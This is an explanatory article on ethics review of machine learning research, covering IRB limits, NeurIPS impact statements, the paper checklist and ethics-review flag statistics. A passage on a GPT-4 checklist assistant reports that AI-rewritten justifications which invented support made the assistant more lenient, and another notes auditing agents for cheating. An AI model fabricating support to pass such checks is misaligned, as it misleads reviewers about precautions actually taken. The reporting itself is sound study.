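# Ethics review of machine learning research: the NeurIPS conference and Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

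## What university ethics boards leave out

In an ethics review, people who do not work on a study examine it for the harm it might do. The best-known form in the United States is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee at a university or hospital that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. IRBs protect the people in the study. Their task does not include assessing societal harm, which is the harm the work might later do to a society, to groups within it or to other societies.

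Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data, has developed largely in that gap. Since 2020, its researchers have tried to fill the gap in two places. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading venue for peer-reviewed machine learning papers, asks authors how their work affects society. At Stanford University, a faculty panel called the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) examines certain projects before they receive their grant money.

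### Where the boards came from and what they can do

American rules on research subjects took their modern form after the Tuskegee scandal. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed some 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama and left them untreated, even after penicillin became the standard cure. The press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions seeking federal health grants for research on people to set up a review board. The Act also created a National Commission to work out how these boards should operate.

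In 1979 the Commission published the Belmont Report, a short statement of three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, and extra protection for people who cannot fully consent. Beneficence means keeping harm low and weighing it against the benefit. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. The principles became binding policy through the Common Rule, the regulation that defines human-subjects research and what an IRB may weigh. Federal departments adopted it jointly in 1991, and a revised version has applied to most new studies since January 2019.

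The current text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* requires an IRB to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. It can suspend or end its approval if researchers ignore its conditions or a subject suffers unexpected serious harm. University officials may stop an approved study, but they may not authorize one without the board's approval.

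University ethics boards rarely refuse a plan outright, according to *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), in which the founders of Stanford's ESR set out their design. A board has leverage because researchers cannot start collecting data or pay participants until it approves their plan.

### Why most machine learning research escapes

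University ethics boards have authority only over research with human subjects, and much machine learning research has none in the legal sense. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a human subject as a living person whom a researcher interacts or intervenes with to get information, or about whom a researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates "identifiable private information". Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing them, or that the information would not become public, as with a medical record.

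Someone who designs a faster training method is studying an algorithm, and someone who downloads a public collection of text never meets the people who wrote it. The Common Rule does not cover data that were never identifiable. It exempts the reuse of identifiable private information that is publicly available. It also exempts researchers who record such information so that nobody can readily tell whom it concerns, provided they neither contact nor re-identify the people. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that AI and the volume of patient data have reopened the question of whether these protections are adequate.

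In practice, IRBs such as Stanford's do not count a project as human-subjects research if it studies an algorithm rather than human behavior. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that most AI research is therefore never reviewed. They name Microsoft Research, which has run a broader ethics program since 2013, as an unusual exception.

The other reason applies even to studies that a board examines. When it weighs a study's risks against its benefits, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" from the work. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example, and this wording was in force in June 2026. The Common Rule may be loosened. In September, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan, reported that the health department had begun work on a rule to redefine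 undue influence over vulnerable subjects. That change would affect how researchers treat participants.

The exclusion is older than the Common Rule. The National Commission recommended it in 1978. A year later, in the Belmont Report, the same Commission acknowledged that research can affect "society at large". The Department of Health and Human Services' *Final Regulations Amending Basic HHS Policy* (1981) reports that a few commentators found the clause unclear and wanted it deleted, while a few others agreed with it. The department kept the clause, explaining that boards should weigh only what may result from the conduct of the research.

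That explanation describes the limit but doesn't justify it. The usual defense is that nobody can forecast such effects well enough to judge a study by them. The health secretary's advisory committee on human research protections (SACHRP) calls them "speculative and often highly contingent" in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). Benya's *Considering the Social Implications of Science* (2011), a thesis on how scientists deal with the consequences of their work, adds a political reason from the bioethicist Alan Fleischman and colleagues, which is that the clause keeps boards out of public controversy. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research*, an analysis of the rules for movable brain scanners, warns that state bodies would face First Amendment problems if they suppressed research they thought misguided.

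These arguments are strongest against a body that can forbid a study. A panel that can only ask questions, or only require a plan for reducing a risk, does less damage when its forecast is wrong. For *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024), Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues asked legal and ethics scholars in 22 countries whether their review bodies may consider the societal implications of biomedical research. Scholars in eight countries reported that the bodies must, and those in thirteen that they may. Only the United States prohibits it. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the rules in most of the thirteen countries don't address the question, and the British contributors said that nobody knows how often committees there look beyond the research period.

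Rothstein, who wrote the American entry, also noted that the clause can be read as protecting participants. If boards could count distant benefits to society, a large enough promised benefit might outweigh the interests of the people in the study. He doubted that IRBs were the right place for societal questions, because few have the expertise, time or budget.

Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Looking Beyond the IRB*. They agree that researchers must foresee and prevent harm to groups, but they reject a proposal to remake IRBs for that purpose. Two of them, Margaret Levi and David Magnus, helped found Stanford's separate review, so they have a stake in the answer. Benya describes the drawback of leaving IRBs as they are: the board is one of the few places where scientists encounter ethical questions at all, so if it leaves out effects on society, they may conclude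 that considering those effects is not part of doing research.

### A face-recognition project under both tests

Suppose a university group wants to sort family albums, so it downloads two million photographs of faces from public web pages and trains a model to tell whether two pictures show the same person. A police force could later use the same model to pick people out of a crowd.

The group never contacts anyone in the photographs. People who post a picture on an open page can hardly expect it to stay private, so the pictures probably do not count as private information. If some did, the exemption for publicly available material would cover them. The board would probably decide that the project needs no review.

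A strict board might hesitate to call a picture public if someone shared it only with friends and a stranger then copied it to an open page. The definition also includes researchers who *generate* identifiable private information, and a model arguably does that when it infers something a named person never disclosed. *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, an article from PRIMR, a professional association for research ethics, recalls a 2017 study in which researchers claimed to recognize sexual orientation from faces. They had trained their algorithm on social media pictures of openly gay people. Critics feared what governments that punish homosexuality might do with such a tool.

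Suppose the group instead photographs 500 volunteers in a laboratory. Because it interacts with them, they are human subjects. The board will read the consent form, ask who can open the image files, and check that the group selected its volunteers fairly. It will still not consider how the police might use the research, even to track one of the 500, because SACHRP places speculative long-term effects beyond the board's scope for participants as well as for their communities.

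Some harms fall between the leaked file and the police camera, and whether boards should consider them is disputed. SACHRP wants boards to consider harm to people outside the study when it follows directly from the research, and to ignore harm that depends on a further chain of events. Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. SACHRP says a board should consider that the results could immediately stigmatize such families, but not that they might lead the authorities to put the families under surveillance. SACHRP only advises, so boards may draw the line elsewhere. Its approach would apply to the face-recognition project as follows.

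| Possible harm | Public photographs | Photographs of volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| People appear in the data without having agreed to it | Probably no review | The board checks consent |
| Image files or names leak | Probably no review | The board checks storage and access |
| The published results stigmatize a group | Probably no review | The board considers it, if it follows SACHRP |
| Police use the model to track people | Probably no review | The board leaves it out as a long-range effect |

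Better treatment of participants does not address the last row. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a face-recognition system with no bias could still help an authoritarian state hunt dissidents.

Careful researchers working with willing volunteers can also overlook risks that arise outside the study. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, an interview with the ESR's founders, Magnus described a team developing wearable robots. The team had thought through every relevant risk to the people who would test the devices, but had not considered the privacy problems that would arise once people wore them outside the laboratory. It could have designed the robots with those problems in mind.

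### Where a review can act

For research on data that identify nobody, SACHRP assigns sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors the duty to prevent harm to groups. Sponsors, institutions and editors each control something that a researcher needs, at different times.

A funder reviews a project first and can withhold money. The researchers have usually not settled on their data or methods by then, so they can change them easily, but reviewers have only a plan to judge. An IRB reviews the project before data collection and can withhold permission to begin. A journal or conference reviews it last and can withhold publication. Its reviewers see what the researchers built, and it also covers work from company laboratories that need no grant and may never deal with an IRB.

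Bernstein and colleagues, who were arguing for their own review at the funding stage, object that review at publication comes after all the important decisions. The problem is real, because by the time a conference rejects a paper, the dataset exists and the authors may already have put the paper and the model online.

Machine learning researchers badly want their papers accepted at conferences, because the field publishes its main results at annual conferences more than in journals. Authors submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline. Several volunteer reviewers, usually without knowing who wrote it, score its originality, correctness and importance, and the authors may reply to their criticisms. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, then recommends acceptance or rejection, and the program chairs, who run the whole selection, make the final decision. The leading conferences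 reject most submissions. An accepted paper counts heavily when a student looks for a first job or a professor comes up for promotion, and a rejection can delay publication by months because the authors must wait for another conference's deadline. Authors therefore have a strong reason to meet any condition attached to acceptance, even though the conference has no legal power over their research.

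The arrangements at NeurIPS and Stanford date from the same short period:

- 2020: NeurIPS requires a broader impact statement, a section in which authors discuss the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. It also starts sending papers that raise ethical concerns to ethics reviewers, volunteers who assess them separately from the technical reviewers.
- 2020–21: Stanford's ESR runs for its first year, on proposals to the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.
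- 2021: NeurIPS replaces the statement with a paper checklist, a set of questions on reproducibility, ethics and impact. It also opens a Datasets and Benchmarks track for papers that present data or tests.
- December 2021: the ESR's founders publish an account of their process in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

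## The NeurIPS impact statements and the checklist that replaced them

The idea of making computer scientists write about the harm their work might do came from the Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery. In 2018 Brent Hecht and other members proposed that authors discuss the negative as well as the positive consequences of their research in every paper they submit. They hoped to show other researchers these consequences and prompt work on reducing the harm. Reviewers would judge only how rigorously authors had disclosed a paper's effects on society, not whether those effects were acceptable.

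### The 2020 rule

NeurIPS adopted much of this in early 2020. Every submitted paper had to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and the statement had to cover both good and bad outcomes. It did not count toward the page limit.

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who did not publish at NeurIPS, pieced together the rest of the rule in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020). Authors whose work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application, could write that the discussion did not apply. The organizers supplied a sentence for them: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." Reviewers had to check whether each paper addressed its broader impact adequately, but the organizers promised not to reject any paper solely because of this section.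 About 9 percent of submissions lacked the section. The program chairs rejected none of them for that, but they required the section in the final version of every accepted paper.

The same call for papers allowed the conference to reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. Hullman noticed that this weakened the promise that an impact statement would not be the sole reason for a rejection. A frank statement might alert a reviewer to a danger they would otherwise have missed, and the reviewer could then flag the paper for ethics review. Even if the statement was not the sole reason for the rejection, it "could have effectively handed over the matches that started the fire". Authors therefore had a slight incentive not to mention risks that reviewers were unlikely to notice.

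### What authors wrote

For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers online, about three-quarters of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Some 84 percent had written their impact statement with only their co-authors' help, and the vast majority had spent less than two hours on it. More than three-quarters of the submitters believed nobody took the statements into account, and nearly nine in ten found it unclear how reviewers would assess them.

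One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another said that the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Abuhamad and Rheault recruited respondents through mailing lists, chat groups and social media, so the survey is better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each one was.

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The average length was 169 words. The shortest statements read only "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, which discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors worked mainly on those questions.

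Ashurst and colleagues read every statement of 60 words or fewer to see who had opted out. They counted 185 papers, about 10 percent, although 45 of those were borderline. The differences between fields were large:

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
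| All papers | 10% | 169 |

The organizers had let theorists opt out of the impact statement, but three-quarters of them still wrote one. Among applied papers, statements averaged 223 words in language processing, even excluding the GPT-3 paper, and 166 words in computer vision, the field that includes face recognition.

Opt-out rates varied less by employer. Academic teams opted out 11 percent of the time, company teams 7 percent, and mixed teams 9 percent. The company figure reflects only eight opt-outs. It also doesn't show whether company researchers are candid, because an author can write a statement that omits a risk that would embarrass the employer.

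Ashurst and colleagues measured candor by counting words. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation". The researchers call this a crude proxy, since an author who mentions a use in hospitals probably means it as a benefit without using any of the listed words.

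Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, reached a similar conclusion by reading the statements. They read them in random order, sorted passages into themes as they went, and stopped at 300, when further statements added little. Some authors discussed only benefits. Others said there was no harm to discuss, in one case because "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Authors commonly summarized the benefits, then conceded in one sentence that a malicious person might misuse the method.

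Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 90 of the 300 statements. Authors often treated it as good in itself and did not say who would gain from it. Bias or fairness appeared in 72 statements and privacy in 58, but effects on the environment appeared in only 30 and effects on work in 19. Some authors used "bias" to mean discrimination, some used it to mean a statistical error, and some did not make clear which they meant.

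Being theoretical was a weaker reason for not discussing a paper's consequences than the rule implied. In 27 statements, the authors said their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In 30 others, they also called their work theoretical but named possible consequences, such as better tools for preventing leaks of private information.

Even so, the requirement prompted discussion that would otherwise have been rare. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Abeba Birhane and others, who studied influential machine learning papers and found that authors almost never openly considered benefits or harms to society.

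### Arguments over the requirement

In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues defend the statements, arguing that the people who build a method are well placed to see its technical limits and likely applications. If they describe a risk early, others have more time to study it or legislate against it. Writing about consequences may also lead researchers to choose different projects later, and the statements together show where the field agrees about its risks.

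Critics answer that knowing how an algorithm works doesn't qualify anyone to predict what a society will do with it. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment that supports them, in which nanoscientists applying for grants had to list the environmental, health, societal and other risks of their projects. Few mentioned the environment and none mentioned future effects on society. Most listed smaller matters such as laboratory safety, and some said later that they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Prunkl and colleagues recommend training, clear guidance and access to such specialists. In the NeurIPS survey, 92 percent of respondents said that examples would have helped them most.

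*A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), which Hullman wrote four years after the first statements, proposed moving the discussion of impact into the part of a paper that covers earlier work. She saw a contradiction in believing that the consequences of research are hard to see while expecting people who have never studied them to describe them well. Authors already know how to place their work among earlier papers, she argued, so they should discuss its impact there and cite scholars who have criticized similar technology. A reader replied that this would be worse than empty statements, which only waste time, because authors close to a deadline would copy the same few citations from one another and critics would rush to write the paper that everyone had to cite. Hullman thought this too pessimistic, since authors whose work was low-risk could still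 decline to discuss impacts.

The International Conference on Machine Learning, another leading venue, later required impact statements too. Empty statements are common enough that it gave authors with little to say a ready-made text, which they could use to state that their work had many potential consequences, none of which they needed to highlight. It also warned them that ethics reviewers would see the statement if someone flagged the paper. More detailed instructions may not solve the problem. Prunkl and colleagues note that authors given too little guidance write poor statements, while those given too much may simply repeat it.

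The incentives are harder to fix. Writing the statement takes time away from the experiments that decide whether reviewers accept the paper, and an author who plays down the risks pleases colleagues and employers. Prunkl and colleagues propose awarding prizes for good statements, encouraging researchers to cite them, and making them a real part of peer review. The last proposal is open to Hullman's objection from 2020 that authors who fear reviewers will use a statement against them have a reason to hide the worst risks. Prizes and citations avoid that problem, but they are small rewards compared with an accepted paper.

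Timing is another weakness, since Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded from the wording of the statements that most authors wrote them after finishing the research. In 2020 they had little choice, because NeurIPS announced the rule when many projects were well advanced. Defenders can reply that writing a statement benefits the author's next project, but this can't be confirmed from the statements alone. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest interviewing authors and comparing their statements with their later work. The reader who criticized Hullman's idea wanted a stricter test, in which the conference would excuse a random half of the papers from the requirement and check a year later whether their effects were any worse.

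### The change in 2021

The 2020 rule lasted one year. The 2021 program chairs consulted a survey of authors, a workshop on the statements and the experience of other fields. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the chairs concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. They replaced the compulsory section with the paper checklist, in which authors had to say whether they had discussed "any potential negative societal impacts". Authors could now put that discussion anywhere in the paper or leave it out. The discussion also counted toward the page limit, and authors could use the extra page the chairs allowed for other material.

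Most papers accepted in 2021 did not discuss their societal impact. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched those papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 papers, or 33 percent. The year before, about 90 percent of authors had made some attempt at one. The search could have missed discussions that used different wording, but a check of a dozen of the remaining papers found none. Even if the search missed one in five discussions, the share would still have been under half.

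Authors who did write a statement tended to place the danger outside their own control. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements. In 33 of them the authors wrote about malicious users, and in 41 about people applying the method in the wrong setting. Many left the problem to future research or to practitioners, who they said should take "care". Others argued that their paper posed no risks beyond those of its subfield as a whole. In 26 statements the authors proposed a way to reduce the harm, but they had carried one out in only five. One of those five teams had designed a faster approximation to reduce its models' energy use.

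The same study covers all 96 public ethics reviews, which concern 50 papers. They give a favorable picture, because the reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private. About 70 percent of the public reviews raised substantive concerns such as discrimination, surveillance or a questionable dataset, and 22 percent dealt with breaches of conference policy, such as missing information about IRB approval. In 64 reviews, the reviewer asked the authors to add something, usually more discussion or documentation. Reviewers asked them to remove something in only six, for example an experiment that predicted whether people were attractive.

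Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and each time they accepted at least part of the advice. Promising changes was easy, since the conference checked them only when it had made acceptance conditional on them. Still, someone with relevant expertise told the authors what they had overlooked, which the 2020 statements had not provided.

### How the checklist works now

The checklist had grown to 16 questions by 2026. NeurIPS tells authors to delete the checklist's instructions before submitting, but *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026), a paper on teaching models geometry, still includes them. Authors answer each question with Yes, No or N/A and add a justification of one or two sentences, even for N/A. NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Reviewers and ethics reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with the final paper.

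Authors must answer the checklist questions, and reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their judgment. Yes is "generally preferable to" No, but an author may answer No with a good reason, and neither No nor N/A is normally a ground for rejection.

Two of the questions bear most directly on societal harm:

- **Code of Ethics.** Authors must say whether their research conforms "in every respect" with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. N/A here means that they have not read the Code. If they answer No, they must explain the special circumstances.
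- **Broader impacts.** Authors must say whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. They may answer N/A if the work has no societal impact, but they must explain why.

The second question has changed since 2021, when it covered only negative impacts. It now comes with the guidance that was missing in 2020. Authors should consider harm from a technology that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse. They need to point out a harmful application only if there is "a direct path" to it. Someone who improves the quality of generated images should mention deepfakes, but someone who designs a general method for training neural networks faster need not. By that test, the group that built a face-recognition model from family albums would have to mention police surveillance.

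A completed checklist answer is short. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can improve scientific machine learning models without human help. They answered Yes to the question on broader impacts, explaining that the paper covers beneficial uses and that an appendix "discusses release scope and potential misuse at a high level".

That appendix is a single paragraph. Zhong and colleagues write that the main benefit is a clearer view of when agents begin to make real scientific progress, and the main risk is that people could transfer stronger methods to "less benign domains". As safeguards, they say they used public scientific tasks, kept the final evaluation away from the agents and audited the agents for cheating.

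A reviewer learns from the checklist alone that a discussion exists, where it is, and that the authors consider it general. A reviewer who follows the reference can also learn that the safeguards make the test results trustworthy but would not stop anyone from using the methods elsewhere, and that the authors do not name the domains they have in mind. The reviewer might also compare the next item, on safeguards for risky releases, where the authors wrote that their data and code "do not present risk for misuse". They may have a good explanation, such as that the risk lies in future methods and not in what they released. The checklist lets the reviewer ask them a precise question about this, which a free-form statement might not have done.

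The checklist helps only if somebody checks the answers. In the geometry paper, the answer on broader impacts cites Appendix H, but the "Social Impact" section is Appendix M.

### A language model as checklist assistant

Checking authors' checklist answers takes a lot of work at a conference with thousands of submissions, so in 2024 Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues tried giving some of it to a language model. Their paper, *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, describes a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that they offered to submitting authors shortly before the deadline. For each question, the model received the authors' answer and justification, the paper and the official guidelines. It returned suggestions and a score of 1 for no problems, 0.5 for small ones or 0 for critical ones. Only the submitting authors saw the results, so the trial could not affect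 the reviewers' decisions.

Authors volunteered 234 papers, and 78 people answered a follow-up survey. More than 70 percent of respondents found the assistant useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or checklist. Thirty-five described specific changes they planned. Authors resubmitted papers in 40 cases, usually with much longer justifications. Goldberg and colleagues do not claim that the assistant caused these revisions, and volunteers who answer a survey are probably more enthusiastic than most authors. The results also cover the whole checklist, which mostly concerns reproducibility and other scientific practice, so they do not show that anyone thought harder about the effects of their research on society.

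Of the 52 people who commented on problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 said that the assistant was too strict. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. The assistant also became significantly more lenient when Goldberg and colleagues had an AI rewrite the justifications, inventing support where necessary. This weakness matters more if a conference wants to use such a tool for enforcement, because relying on its scores would reward authors for how well they described their precautions, whether or not they had taken any.

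## How NeurIPS reviews papers flagged for ethical concerns

The checklist relies on authors to notice problems in their own work. NeurIPS also has ethics reviewers, who read a paper after a technical reviewer or area chair flags it for ethical concerns. In 2020, the first year of this process, 13 papers went through ethics review. In 2024, reviewers flagged nearly a thousand.

### A flagged paper in 2026

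Suppose the group that trained a face-recognition model on two million web photographs submits its paper to the main track in 2026. The technical reviewers finish in late June, and the last part of their form covers ethical concerns. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells them to request an ethics review if they see a possible major concern and want an expert's opinion. They then tick one or more of eight areas. For this paper, a reviewer might tick "Data privacy, copyright, and consent" and "Human rights (including surveillance)".

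A reviewer who is already sure of a major problem should take it to the area chair instead. The handbook's examples include a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal and a paper that fails to discuss dual use, the possibility that work done for a good purpose could be used for a harmful one. The committee can then ask for a revision or reject the paper. Unaddressed ethical problems are also one of the reasons to give a paper the lowest overall score. A paper can therefore be rejected on ethical grounds without any ethics reviewer seeing it, and the published figures on ethics review would not include it.

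Each ethics reviewer takes up to five papers, and in 2026 most worked between July 6 and 20. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) describes their task as confirming or refuting the concern behind the flag. They also look for concerns that the technical reviewers missed and suggest ways to reduce the risk, though authors need not remove it completely. For the face-recognition paper, they might ask how the group collected the photographs and whether it could limit who gets the model.

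The authors received their reviews on July 22 and had five days to reply, followed by a week of discussion. They could promise changes but not submit a new version. The area chair and technical reviewers then weighed the ethics reviewers' comments along with everything else, and authors learned the decision on September 24.

Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the main program committee's reviews as the "sole decision-making process". The committee may reject a paper for gross violations of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, whatever its scientific quality, but NeurIPS expects this to be rare and in past cases gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. On the review form, however, NeurIPS tells reviewers that a request for ethics review implies concerns that "would constitute rejection if they are substantiated". A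 reviewer who takes the form literally will flag only the worst papers, while one who has read the call may flag any paper whose authors could use advice.

If NeurIPS accepts the paper, it publishes the technical reviews and the discussion. It publishes the ethics reviews only if the authors agree, and it does not publicly label papers as flagged.

### What the Code of Ethics forbids

NeurIPS released a provisional Code of Ethics in 2022 and adopted it in April 2023. Its rules on how researchers treat people and data are fairly firm. Authors must pay participants and crowd workers at least the local minimum wage. They must submit studies of human participants to their institution's review, or to an equivalent informal review if no formal process exists. Anyone who builds a dataset from real people's data should ask those people for consent or explain why that was impossible. If a dataset's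 creators have withdrawn it, authors should use it only to audit or criticize it.

These rules also cover public data, which the Common Rule does not, so the face-recognition group has to explain why it did not ask the people in the photographs for consent.

The Code's section on societal harm is less strict. Authors "should consider" whether their technology could injure people, enable discrimination or damage the environment, and should communicate the consequences they foresee. The section has few outright bans, but NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. Researchers who have considered and written about police use of their model have done most of what the Code requires, even if police use is likely. Reviewers can therefore find a gross violation more easily in how authors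 obtained their data than in how society may use their results.

NeurIPS may revoke a paper's publication, inform the authors' institutions and impose sanctions at future conferences. It may also open an investigation after the conference.

### The 2020 pilot

In the first year, a paper flagged by a reviewer could go to ethics review only if the area chair shared the concern, according to NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020). The program chairs forwarded only those with strong technical reviews. Thirteen of the 9,467 submissions met both conditions.

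*The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes the program chairs' account at length. The chairs had recruited 22 ethics reviewers. Four of the thirteen papers "were rejected because of ethical considerations" after a discussion that included the technical reviewers, the area chairs and the program chairs. Seven were accepted on the condition that their authors make required changes. Some had to rewrite their impact statement, and others had to, for example, remove a problematic dataset.

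Descriptions of the 2020 rules conflict on whether a paper could be rejected on ethical grounds alone. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, Michael Littman, the communications chair, said that reviewers and area chairs would judge papers on "technical contributions only", though flagged papers would get special consideration. But NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) allowed rejection on ethical grounds, and four papers with strong technical reviews were apparently rejected for that reason alone.

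Authors had little way of knowing what standard they had to meet. In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that until then no public guidelines explained which practices or outcomes counted as ethically relevant. The blog post's author had the same worry, and could imagine legitimate reasons for the four rejections but saw "a fine line" between those and rejecting a paper because its conclusions are unwelcome. The 2021 guidelines, which preceded the Code of Ethics, were partly a response to requests for more transparency.

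### The record since 2021

In 2021 NeurIPS dropped both filters. A single reviewer could trigger an ethics review, and the chairs assigned ethics reviewers even to papers likely to be rejected on technical grounds. The rise from 13 papers to 265 is therefore largely due to the rule change.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Ethics reviewers | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 sent to ethics review | 22 | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted |
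| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 105 | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 (4.4% or 4.6%) | 128 | 4 data papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.77%) | 396 | None |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.48%) | 377 | None |
| 2025 | 21,575 | No count | 641 | None |

The submissions for 2021 and 2025 cover the main track only, and those for 2022 to 2024 include the Datasets and Benchmarks track.

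*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of any year's ethics review. NeurIPS included all eight conditionally accepted papers in the conference. It added the Datasets and Benchmarks track to the process late. Reviewers in that track flagged ten more papers, and the track rejected one of them partly on ethical grounds.

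Published counts of the papers flagged at NeurIPS 2022 differ. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported 419 in the main track and 81 in the data track. A year later, the next ethics chairs reported 362 and 112 for the same conference, without explaining the difference.

NeurIPS's *Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the 2024 figures but not the outcomes. If every flagged paper that year had received two ethics reviews, the average ethics reviewer would have written five, twice as many as in 2023. NeurIPS's *Fact Sheet* (2025) reports a much larger pool of reviewers but not the number of flagged papers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) does not mention ethics review. The rules for 2026 are public, but the results apparently are not yet.

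In both 2021 and 2023, about a fifth of flags concerned a paper's applications and impact, although some flags for discrimination also concern harm to society. In 2021 reviewers flagged 52 papers for inappropriate applications and impact, 51 for privacy and security, and 47 for research integrity, which includes plagiarism. In 2023, 76 of 395 flagged main-track papers were listed under applications and impact (NeurIPS, 2023).

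Discrimination, bias and fairness was the largest category in 2023, with 122 papers, up from 47 the year before. The ethics chairs said the rate had nearly tripled, but they had divided the 2023 counts by the 2022 total. They had also changed the form to require reviewers to choose an area. In 2022 reviewers could leave the area blank or tick "I don't know", and they did one or the other for 118 papers, so some of the increase may be papers that would previously have had no category.

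A flag rate depends on the papers, on what reviewers notice, and on what they think the flag is for. The 2023 chairs also interpreted the fall in the overall flag rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The same reasoning would imply that researchers took ethics less seriously in 2024, when the rate rose above its 2022 level.

### How much depends on the reviewer

In a 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues tested how consistently reviewers use the flag by assigning each of 882 papers to two separate committees, without telling the committees (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only 3 papers in common.

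Committees that flagged papers at random would have agreed on about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. For the flags it is about 0.11, which is a rough estimate because it rests on three papers that both committees flagged.

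Ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often. Two of them read each of 202 flagged papers that year, and the percentages that Bengio and colleagues report imply that neither saw an ethical issue in about 35 percent of the papers, both saw one in 39 percent, and they disagreed on 26 percent. By the same calculation, the two committees' recommendations to accept or reject a paper differed for 23 percent of the 882 papers.

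| Judgment | Papers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two committees: should this paper be flagged? | 882 | about 0.11 |
| Two committees: should this paper be accepted? | 882 | about 0.35 |
| Two ethics reviewers: does this flagged paper have an ethical issue? | 202 | about 0.49 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the technical reviewers, who had to pick out a few papers from a large number while judging everything else about them, whereas ethics reviewers started with papers that somebody already suspected. Ethics reviewers also found it harder to agree on whether the authors had adequately acknowledged an issue, and disagreed on about 35 percent of papers.

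Flagging is a weaker step than the ethics review that follows, and its errors are harder to correct. If two ethics reviewers disagree, the area chair can read both opinions and the authors can answer them, but no ethics reviewer sees a paper that no one flags. In 2021, 97 percent of flagged papers had a flag from only one of their reviewers, so each would probably have had no ethics review if that reviewer had been assigned a different paper.

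### Wrong flags and missed papers

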